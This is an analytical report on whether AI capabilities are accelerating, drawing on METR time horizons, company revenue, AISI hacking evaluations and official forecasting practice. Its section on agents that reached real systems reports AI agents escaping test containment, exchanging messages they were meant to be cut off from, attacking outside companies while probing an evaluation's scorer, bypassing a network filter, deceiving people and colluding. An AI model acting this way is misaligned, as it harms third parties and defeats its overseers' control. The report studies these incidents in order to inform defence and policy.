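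The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. People spending the whole $10,000 at the estimated rate would have gained about 4%. METR calls the budget at which an AI model and a person achieve equal gains the "expenditure horizon", and its estimates ranged from zero to $3,300. The best models were cheaper than people below that amount and more expensive above it.

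The speedrun's maintainer thought that the project could in principle adopt about 70% of the models' ideas, but that many were not very original. The models gained little even though their score was perfectly checkable, which shows that choosing what to try next is difficult even when success is measured by run time. But the newer models clearly beat the older ones, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

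Agents that rarely have good ideas can still be very useful to people who have them. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers, to separate questions, were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its headcount. If a team with agents and 60% of its staff gets as much done as a full team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is close to Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6 times for Claude Mythos at Anthropic, and far below the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in Slack polls. The true figure could be lower, because a team that lost staff might drop its least valuable work first.

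### Revenue and other evidence against the sceptics

Customers pay for work rather than test scores, which is why Todd calls revenue a favourite benchmark and the hardest one to game. By Todd's figures, revenue at the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 (doubling about every seven months), 4.7-fold in 2025 (about every five and a half months) and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026 (about every four months). This growth would be hard to explain if models were improving only on tests.

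Part of the acceleration comes from adding together the revenues of two companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose the rates are exactly 3.5 and 10. If Anthropic starts a year with 10% of the combined revenue, the total grows 4.2-fold. If it starts with 40%, the total grows 6.1-fold, although neither company has sped up.

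That explains only part of the faster growth. At those constant rates, Anthropic would have needed about three-quarters of the combined revenue at the start of 2026 to produce the growth seen early that year. In the spring, Todd still described Anthropic having more than half as something in the future. Anthropic's own growth had also jumped. Its revenue tripled in three months, a pace that would multiply it by 81 over a year. Todd thought this was unlikely to last because there was not enough computing power to serve so many customers.

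The rising price of that computing power is another sign of real demand. The cost of renting AI chips has historically fallen by about 30% a year as newer chips became more efficient, but it rose by about 30% in the four months before Todd wrote. Todd was unsure whether this was the start of a trend or a brief effect of popular coding products.

Revenue can also surge while capability improves steadily. A tool that fails slightly too often is worth little to a company, but one more ordinary improvement may lead thousands of companies to buy it. Most importantly, customers may be paying mainly for programming, where results are comparatively easy to check. Todd's figures are therefore strong evidence that gains extend beyond benchmarks, but much weaker evidence that they extend to work that requires judgement.

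Tests could also understate progress. If a small gain in reliability lets people stop checking every step, an index might rise by only a point or two while the time saved doubles.

### A lower line can still steepen

Even a large gap between tests and real work says little by itself about acceleration. Let M be the time horizon on tests, W the horizon on real work and G the gap between them, so that W = M/G. Taking logarithms gives

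log₂ W = log₂ M − log₂ G.

The number of doublings per year in real work therefore equals the number on tests minus the number of times the gap doubles. A constant gap lowers the line for real work without changing its slope. A gap that widens at a steady rate makes the slope shallower, but the line still steepens when progress on tests speeds up. The table shows what happens if test horizons go from doubling every eight months to doubling every four.

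| Quantity | Before | After, if the gap widens at the same rate | After, if the gap widens faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test horizon, doublings per year | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Gap, doublings per year | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Real-work horizon, doublings per year | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

In the middle column, real work falls further behind the tests every year, but its rate of progress still quadruples. In the last column, progress on real work doesn't accelerate at all. Someone who thinks that the speed-up exists only on tests therefore has to show that the gap began to widen faster at about the time the tests sped up, because the gap can be wide, or even widening, while real work also speeds up. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks could have made the gap widen faster, but nobody has published records of real research from before 2024 that would show whether it did.

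Errors in METR's human times affect its trend in a similar way. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for failed human attempts and uncertainty in the recorded times. An error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed attempts would lengthen them by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the doubling time. Testing this would require METR to release more data.

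OpenAI's figures from March to October give only one rate of progress on real research, and measuring acceleration requires two. The figures in its September post went back to January, but OpenAI has since changed its method, so joining the two series could show a change in the rate that never happened. Google has published figures for only one period, so its rate of progress can't be calculated yet.

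## Are the capabilities that security agencies watch growing faster?

Security agencies worry most about AI helping people break into computer systems or make biological weapons. Researchers have measured a growth rate only for hacking. Their estimate of that rate rose sharply in early 2026. The next models did even better, but the tests were too easy to measure how much better.

### Doubling times for hacking tasks

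The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking much as METR measures software work. Models attempt self-contained tasks that require finding and exploiting a weakness in a target system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* focuses on the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

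In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trend lines. AISI says it is unclear whether these results are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

AISI describes the drop in doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 as an acceleration, but much of the drop probably comes from re-estimating the trend. If both figures described the period since late 2024, the horizon would have doubled about one and a half times by November 2025 and three times by February. It would then have doubled one and a half times in three months, far faster than either estimate. If the November figure also covers an earlier period, it includes the slower years before reasoning models,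 and the two periods overlap. In either case, dividing 8 by 4.7 does not show how much the rate rose.

The 4.7-month figure itself looks fairly solid. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, and AISI gets 4.2 months when it applies the same success rate to METR's software tasks.

The size of the later jump is much harder to judge. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes). Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps old and new models comparable, but newer models benefit most from more tokens, so it probably hides some of the recent progress.

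Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the gains are not limited to one model family. If only Anthropic had seen a jump, the unusual size of Mythos might have explained it, but GPT-5.5 is another company's model. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. The rates were 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 after Mythos Preview, so an outsider who followed only each company's most recent release could have missed the jump at Anthropic.

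According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models succeeded on under 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and about half in 2025, when a model first completed an expert-level task. That is fast progress, but percentages on tasks of different difficulty don't give a growth rate.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

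AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold in the network and faces no defenders. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

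AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports results from a much harder range. Zero Energy imitates the network of a research company with modern protections, and its designers deliberately left no route in. The model has no login credentials and must gain administrative control of the research systems.

| Range | Model | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
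| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The two versions of Mythos Preview may differ less than their scores suggest. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports three successes for the early version. Each version made ten attempts, and if the two were equally good, the later one would still lead by at least the observed margin nearly one time in five. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and that is better evidence that it improved.

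Steady progress on long attacks can look sudden, as it can on other tasks with many steps. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate on each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the share of attacks completed, from three in ten to six in ten.

The results on Zero Energy still surprised its builders. They spent five months on the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

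GPT-6.2 Astra also did the job faster and more cheaply than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched less than three months earlier. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the newer model's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for the older model. This nearly threefold speedup can't be compared with a doubling time, though, because running time depends partly on how quickly OpenAI's servers produce text.

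Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's many caveats. Testers had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security staff watching it, one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and there were no real users or cloud services. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that the models began "from a position of assumed compromise".

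These caveats matter more for judging how capable a model is than for comparing models, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantages and failed every time. The results may also understate capability, because AISI thinks larger budgets, better tools or a human helper could all improve them.

According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, AISI says cyber capabilities advanced faster in 2026 than it had forecast, even though it kept raising its forecasts all year. A steady trend can also cause repeated surprises if forecasters underestimate its rate. If the horizon doubles every 4 months, it grows eightfold in a year, but someone who thinks it doubles every 8 months will predict only a 2.8-fold rise. Forecasters who keep raising their estimates should eventually catch up with a steady trend, though. AISI had not caught up by December, which is modest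 evidence that the rate was still rising.

The security firm Irregular found a more uneven pattern in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model averaged 100% on short tasks that involved finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94%. On tasks that tested evading detection, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

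This seems to conflict with AISI's description of Zero Energy as a hardened network, but the two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI uses the word in defining its "Critical" cyber threshold. A model reaches that threshold if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached the threshold. Zero Energy mainly tests whether a model can plan and carry out a whole attack, and it cannot show how a model would perform against a hardened company whose staff are fighting back.

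Because the evasion score has stayed flat, watching a network for intruders is probably still worthwhile. Defenders have a much better chance of stopping an agent that finds every flaw but triggers an alarm half the time than one that also avoids detection.

### Agents that reached real systems

In 2026, AI agents also got into real organisations' computer systems while companies were testing them. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, on 11–13 July during a cyber evaluation. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

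Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations it had misconfigured, the earliest of which dated back to April. Claude Mythos 5 planted software that ran on 15 outside systems. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident, and OpenAI reported that an agent in training had bypassed a network filter and reached an outside chatbot.

These cases provide evidence that ranges cannot, because the targets were real organisations with staff. The agents got in without anyone telling them to attack those organisations, so current models can break into at least some working companies. But nobody has published how many real systems the agents tried and failed to enter, so there is no success rate to compare with AISI's.

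The incidents are even weaker evidence about the pace of progress, because their number depends on how many agents companies run, how much access the agents have, and how carefully anyone looks for trouble afterwards. A company that ran ten times as many agents with the same faulty barrier could expect about ten times as many escapes, even if its models had not improved. The disclosure dates are also misleading. Anthropic's disclosure came two weeks after Hugging Face's, but the evaluations it described had begun three months earlier.

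These intrusions are strong evidence of poor containment. OpenAI's agents had a channel to one another that they should not have had. On 20 July, the company identified them as the likely attackers, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. Anthropic's evaluations connected to systems they were supposed to be separate from. Better barriers might have prevented all of these intrusions without making any model less capable.

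Even specialists make such mistakes. AISI made a configuration error on Zero Energy, but it ran that test with the internet off, so the error distorted a result instead of harming another company.

In August AISI reported incidents of its own, according to UKTN's *NCSC concerned over unsanctioned actions of frontier AI models* (2026). In separate instances, agents had tried to attack widely shared software, deceive real people, plant malicious code and collaborate with other agents. AISI concluded that harm could come from agents companies are testing internally as well as from people who misuse public models. Restricting a model's release therefore offers less protection, because the most capable models exist inside companies before anyone else can use them.

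AISI later tested how often such behaviour succeeds. The Next Web reported in September that GPT-6 Astra, running in simulation with some of its safeguards off, completed an attack outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures count only completed attacks, so Astra's higher rate may reflect greater capability rather than a greater inclination to misbehave. OpenAI considers Astra the better aligned of the two.

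Criminals and hostile states, by contrast, use AI to attack on purpose. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Attackers connected models to ordinary hacking tools and let the models plan, check the results and try again. Some of the attacks took services offline or gave intruders a foothold. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, although neither the weaknesses nor the capabilities were new.

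On 30 November the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions appeared to have involved AI tools. The government has not named the tools, and the investigation continues. The NCSC's annual incident count, which showed a fall in serious cases, ended on 31 August, so it does not include this attack or the recent rise in attacks. If the rise continues, next year's figures will show it. But the rise began when attackers adopted a new way of using models, and attacks could keep increasing for that reason alone.

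### Biology has no growth rate

Biology has no trend line comparable to AISI's. According to the department's summary of AISI's report, AI systems outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and help non-experts with laboratory work that was previously beyond them. However, the only randomised trial of whether AI helps novices in the laboratory, which had 153 participants and used models from mid-2025, found no significant difference on its main outcome.

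The trial weakens any claim that those models made novices competent, but it could easily have missed a smaller effect. If half of the participants had AI and half would have succeeded without it, the gap between the groups would have to be about 16 percentage points to be statistically significant. If only one novice in twenty could succeed without AI, the success rate would have to roughly triple to be significant. Officials would care about much smaller effects for a danger as serious as a biological weapon.

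A single trial also measures capabilities at only one point in time. Measuring a rate of progress would take at least two similar trials with models released at different times, and measuring acceleration would take three. AISI can run a new model through its hacking tasks in days because a program checks the results. For a biology trial, researchers have to recruit people, train them in safety and wait for cells to grow. By the time they publish the results, companies have replaced the models used in the trial. No one has yet published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

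Companies have had to decide on safeguards without such evidence. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

This doesn't contradict the trial, which studied novices rather than well-resourced groups. A trained team may need help only with an occasional hard question, while a beginner may fail at basic handling however good the advice is. The two findings concern different people and different models, so they can't be combined to show a trend.

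A threshold decision is a poor measure of pace because it has only two possible results. A model can improve for years without reaching the threshold, or barely cross it. Companies also take precautions when they cannot rule out a danger, so a cluster of such decisions could mean that models are improving faster or that companies have become more cautious. An official who wants to know how soon AI could help a small group make a weapon has judgements about particular models, but no trend to project.

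### How long a capability stays restricted

A company can limit who uses its best models and monitor how people use them. It loses that control over a capability once someone releases an open-weight model that has it, because anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and remove its safeguards. Restricted access can therefore keep a capability out of general circulation for no longer than open-weight models take to catch up with the frontier.

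AISI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier in cyber capabilities by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, quoted by Help Net Security, says the lag is now 4 to 6 months. He expects open models with hacking abilities comparable to those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra during 2027. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September 2026, so a lag of 4 to 6 months would put comparable open models between January and March 2027.

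Open-weight models also trail closed ones substantially in general ability. On the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the leading open-weight model in September was Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, with 46.3 by the company's own account, while Claude Opus 5.5 had 58. This gap can't be converted into months without knowing when a closed model first scored 46.3, so AISI's cyber estimate is more useful to officials.

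The gap in ability may not have narrowed at all, even though open-weight developers appear to be catching up. The table converts the lag into a difference in task length, using the same formula as for one country's lead over another.

| | Lag | Doubling time | Frontier's advantage in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 2025 | 6–10 months | 8 months | 1.7x to 2.4x |
| 2026 | 4–6 months | 4.7 months | 1.8x to 2.4x |

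On these figures, open-weight models are as far behind in capability as before, and the time lag is shorter only because all developers are progressing faster. The calculation is rough, given the doubts about AISI's 8-month figure, but it shows how acceleration can cut officials' warning time even if open-weight developers don't narrow the capability gap.

The lag could also be longer for a capability that arrives in a jump. If the Astra models depend on very large training runs, developers with fewer chips may need longer than usual to match them. But an open model doesn't have to match Astra to be dangerous, since attackers already do damage by exploiting old weaknesses.

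Attackers may not have to wait for an open model either. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, in the company's tests of attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden help with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with this large improvement, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once, if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success. OpenAI monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to users it considers risky, which should make repeated attempts harder. These measures give defenders more time, but how much that helps depends on how many flaws they repair.

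### When faster discovery helps defenders

AI that finds a flaw is equally useful to someone who wants to fix it and someone who wants to exploit it. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said the UK government was finding vulnerabilities that would previously have taken weeks or months to find, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*. Whether faster discovery makes a system safer depends on who used to find its flaws first and on how long repairs take.

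Suppose defenders would find a flaw L days before attackers with the old methods, and AI makes both sides' searches s times as fast. If a repair takes P days from discovery to installation, and attackers can exploit the flaw as soon as they find it, the system is exposed for

P − L/s days,

or not at all if the result is below zero. L is negative if attackers used to find the flaw first. The table uses a head start of 60 days for one side or the other.

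| Who found the flaw first | Repair time | Exposure at the old pace | Searches 10 times as fast | Searches 60 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders | 30 days | None | 24 days | 29 days |
| Attackers | 30 days | 90 days | 36 days | 31 days |
| Defenders | 1 day | None | None | None |
| Attackers | 1 day | 61 days | 7 days | 2 days |

Faster discovery hurts defenders who used to find flaws before attackers but repair them slowly, because it shrinks the head start that protected them. It helps defenders who used to find flaws after attackers, because attackers have less time alone with each flaw. As searches get faster, the time a flaw stays exposed approaches the time it takes to repair in every case, so finding flaws first matters less and exposure depends increasingly on how fast defenders patch.

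This supports the NCSC's advice, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, to fix vulnerabilities in exposed systems "within hours, not days". The advice is hard to follow because a rushed patch can break the system it is meant to protect, and many organisations test updates for days before installing them. The NCSC also tells organisations to take old systems offline if they cannot scan, patch or monitor them. P has no upper limit for such systems, so finding a vulnerability earlier helps defenders only by giving them a reason to disconnect the system.

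Software makers can avoid this race by using AI to find flaws before release, when attackers usually can't examine the product. *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, suggests also checking the open-source components they use.

Access to source code, the human-readable version of a program, gives defenders a further advantage. According to The Decoder, the security firm XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. A company can give a model its private code, which an outside attacker would have to steal. Defenders lose this advantage with open-source software such as PHP, because everyone can read the code.

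Some evidence suggests that AI can also repair software flaws. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest for systems that find and fix flaws automatically. In the final, which ended in August 2025, seven teams' systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43, at $152 per fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. In the semi-final a year earlier, they had found 37%.

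That is quick progress on defence, but 27 of the 70 flaws were still unpatched, and an attacker may need only one. The contest also covered only writing the patches. In a hospital or a power company, someone still has to test each patch, schedule downtime and install it on every machine, and better AI models do much less to speed up that work.

When the best models are restricted to trusted users, only defenders get the faster search at first. Suppose such a model finds 600 serious flaws in an organisation's systems, and staff can fix 60 a month. If attackers get an equivalent model 6 to 10 months later, staff will have fixed 360 to 600 of the flaws by then. If the lag is 4 to 6 months, they will have fixed only 240 to 360. Doubling the repair rate to 120 a month would more than make up for the shorter lag.

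Organisations that patch fairly quickly have the most to lose from further acceleration, because their present habits are only just good enough. For example, if searches went from 10 to 60 times as fast, an organisation that patches in a week and used to be 60 days ahead of attackers would be exposed for six days instead of one. Further acceleration matters little to organisations that already patch too slowly.

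## How official assessments handle an uncertain rate

Organisations whose defences are only just fast enough need to know how quickly AI will improve over the next year. Governments would like to tell them, but they rely mostly on others for that information. Their sources are their own testing institutes, what companies choose to disclose, and public charts.

### How governments learn the pace

UK AISI comes closest to measuring the pace directly. It tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it and has calculated its own doubling time for hacking. The US has a similar body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both have relied on companies agreeing to give them early access. An institute that receives a finished model a few weeks before launch can measure what the model does, but it learns little about how long the model took to build or which models the company is already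 training.

Briefings usually follow an event. Senator Warner's account of what the NSA had told him concerned one startling model. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on 30 September 2026. METR says it covered the Hugging Face incident, wider patterns in the risks from AI agents, and how to anticipate the next incident. Such briefings are useful to legislators but are a poor way to follow a trend, because legislators hear most in the months when something has gone wrong.

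Published charts are better for trends, though they have gaps. METR warns readers not to treat its time horizons as a complete record of the most capable models. Testing one model typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR has too few staff to test them all. It also publishes a horizon only once the model is public. In August 2026, METR's chart still had no figure for GPT-5.5, one of the two models that UK AISI had found well above its own trend for hacking.

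Officials' experience of AI can mislead them too. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) points out that the biggest advances that year were in coding agents, which most journalists and policymakers never use. The longest time horizon METR had measured rose from 41 minutes to 2 hours 53 minutes in twelve months. Someone who used a chatbot to look up facts would hardly have noticed the improvement, because older models already answered those questions well enough.

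When evidence about the rate of AI progress is thin, officials rely on assumptions. In a briefing book for policymakers, FAS (2026) observes that beliefs about AI's trajectory, often unstated, shape which risks officials prioritize. An official who thinks AI is mostly hype and one who expects superintelligence can set different priorities after reading the same chart.

### What the public record leaves out

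Outsiders often cannot test a company's strongest models. According to The Indian Express, the first of the three recent unreleased models behind METR's estimate for Anthropic finished training in July. It was still unreleased when METR published its findings on 5 November, at least three months later. If horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of about 1.7 in three months.

A delay of constant length hides the level of AI but not its rate of progress. If every company kept each new model to itself for three months, the public trend would have the right slope and simply run three months late. The slope becomes misleading when the delay changes. If the true doubling time is d and the delay grows by g months every month, the public sees a doubling time of

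d / (1 − g).

If companies increase the time they hold models back from three months to six over a year, g is 0.25, and a true doubling time of 4 months looks like 5.3 months. Officials would think progress was slowing when it was as fast as ever inside the companies. A company that delayed releases for safety would unintentionally contribute to this effect. A rush of early releases would make progress appear to accelerate when it hadn't.

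Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged, in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, that policymakers have difficulty getting a strong sense of the rate of AI progress because most research happens inside the leading companies. Yet Infobae reports that Anthropic's redactions mean the public must trust METR's judgement more than is ideal. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that says AI will soon double its pace of progress, and wants AI companies to compete over who publishes the most.

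OpenAI thinks companies should have to track and publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The usefulness of these indicators would depend largely on which ones the government chose. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. At that growth rate, the figure would increase more than 300-fold in a year, but nobody expects research to go 300 times as fast. Success rates on real tasks would be more informative if companies used the same method in every report.

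Governments might eventually be able to check some claims without seeing a company's secrets. IFP, an American think tank, proposes that CAISI lead a consortium with industry to develop verification technology and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre. That would take time, and officials have to judge the pace of AI progress now.

### The language of probability

Intelligence analysts in the United States and the UK use set phrases for probabilities, so that readers don't have to guess what "likely" means.

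| US phrase | US range | UK phrase | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 5% or less |

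Analysts also rate their confidence as low, moderate or high, depending on how good their sources and reasoning are. Confidence is different from probability: two people might both put a coin's chance of heads at 50%, but someone who has tossed it a thousand times can say so with more confidence than someone who has never seen it. Under American rules, analysts should not state a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

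These phrases work best for events. The NCSC's ransomware forecast for 2028, for example, will turn out either right or wrong. The claim that "AI progress is likely to be accelerating" is much harder to check because it does not specify how much or on which measure. An analyst could instead forecast an event, such as a released model scoring above 174 on the ECI by the end of March 2027. Probabilities for several scores would show the range of rates the analyst considers possible.

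### Two official assessments

ODNI published its *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) on 18 March. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) calls AI a "major subtheme" of the assessment and highlights its use in combat and its importance to economic competition. Kozlowskyj's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) adds that US intelligence agencies consider AI and quantum computing central to national security and see China as the most prominent competitor.

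Those judgements rank threats and rivals, and they would hold at any of METR's doubling times. In the 2025 edition, the agencies used one of their strongest probability phrases, judging that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. That judgement concerned China's plans, which spies can investigate. Stolen documents are much less help in predicting how fast AI will advance, because the companies building it don't know either.

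The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes three plausible paths for AI progress to 2030: it could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. More than 100 experts wrote the report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

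That is a very wide range. A plateau now would leave the best models at tasks that take a person about a work week, while even METR's slowest doubling time would take them to about five years of human work by the end of 2030. In February, before METR's investigation at Anthropic, the experts were right not to claim more than they knew. But a list of possibilities without probabilities does little to help a minister choose between them. Ministers can use it to justify what they already prefer, citing the plateau if they want to wait or the acceleration if they want emergency powers.

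### How well officials judge uncertainty

Set phrases and ranges help only if the people using them are good at judging probabilities. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners while they were studying at four military colleges. Every official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for a total of 63,130 judgements. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

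Officials were badly overconfident. Statements they considered 90% likely were true only 57% of the time, and those they considered 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They were also overconfident when they used words instead of numbers, since statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time.

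Friedman graded the officials with Brier scores, which average

(probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. The average official scored 0.28, and 68% of them did worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to every question. They did know something, because the statements they thought more likely were true more often. They simply claimed too much certainty. Someone who says 90% about statements that are true 57% of the time scores about 0.35 on them, while someone who says 57% scores about 0.25.

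The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were shown. Friedman asked some of them for the chances that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others for the chances of the reverse. Across 280 such pairs, the average answers added up to 110% instead of 100%. An agency may therefore get too high a probability whether it asks its analysts if AI progress has accelerated or if the rate has stayed the same. It could put the two questions to different analysts and check whether the average answers total more than 100%.

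These numbers don't apply directly to AI assessments, so it would be a mistake to treat the NCSC's "highly likely" as 57%. The officials answered quickly and alone, whereas an intelligence assessment goes through weeks of research and review. Studies of real assessments disagree with one another. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts that found underconfidence, and one of American estimates on nuclear proliferation that found overconfidence at first and improvement later. But the finding that officials can improve quickly does carry over. Those who spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence scored better on average than those who did not (0.274 against 0.291).

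### Forecasters have often guessed too low

Overconfidence is a reason to widen a forecast's range, but it doesn't show whether the forecast is too high or too low. Forecasts of AI test scores have mostly been too low. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025.

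People who study the trend closely have also underestimated it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* concerns the length of tasks that models can do without writing out intermediate steps. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now estimate that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. Because Astra solves nearly all of their tasks, they can only narrow the figure to between 8 minutes and an hour, but even 8 minutes exceeds their prediction for 2028.

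Some forecasts have been too high. According to Naam, a chart from the original *AI 2027* scenario projected that models would by now complete software tasks that take people months, but METR's latest figure is nearer a week. Forecasts that miss badly also get more attention than those that come close. The record is good evidence that most forecasters have underestimated progress on tests, but weaker evidence about real work, where progress has been slower. An official planning for next year should probably raise the central forecast for test scores and keep a wide range around it.

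### How much warning a given pace would leave

Suppose officials are worried about models that can succeed half the time on tasks that take a person a month, or 167 hours of work. In May, METR could say only that the best model's horizon was at least 16 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings.

Newer figures put the starting point higher. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026) cites The Information's account of METR's November update, in which recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. It gives a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days). The work-week figure is second-hand and suspiciously round, but it roughly agrees with Benjamin Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours, which Naam reproduces. Starting from 40 hours, it would take only 2.06 doublings to reach a month of work.

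The last column of the table subtracts 78 days, the time from 3 September, when OpenAI began releasing Astra, to the day METR published its update.

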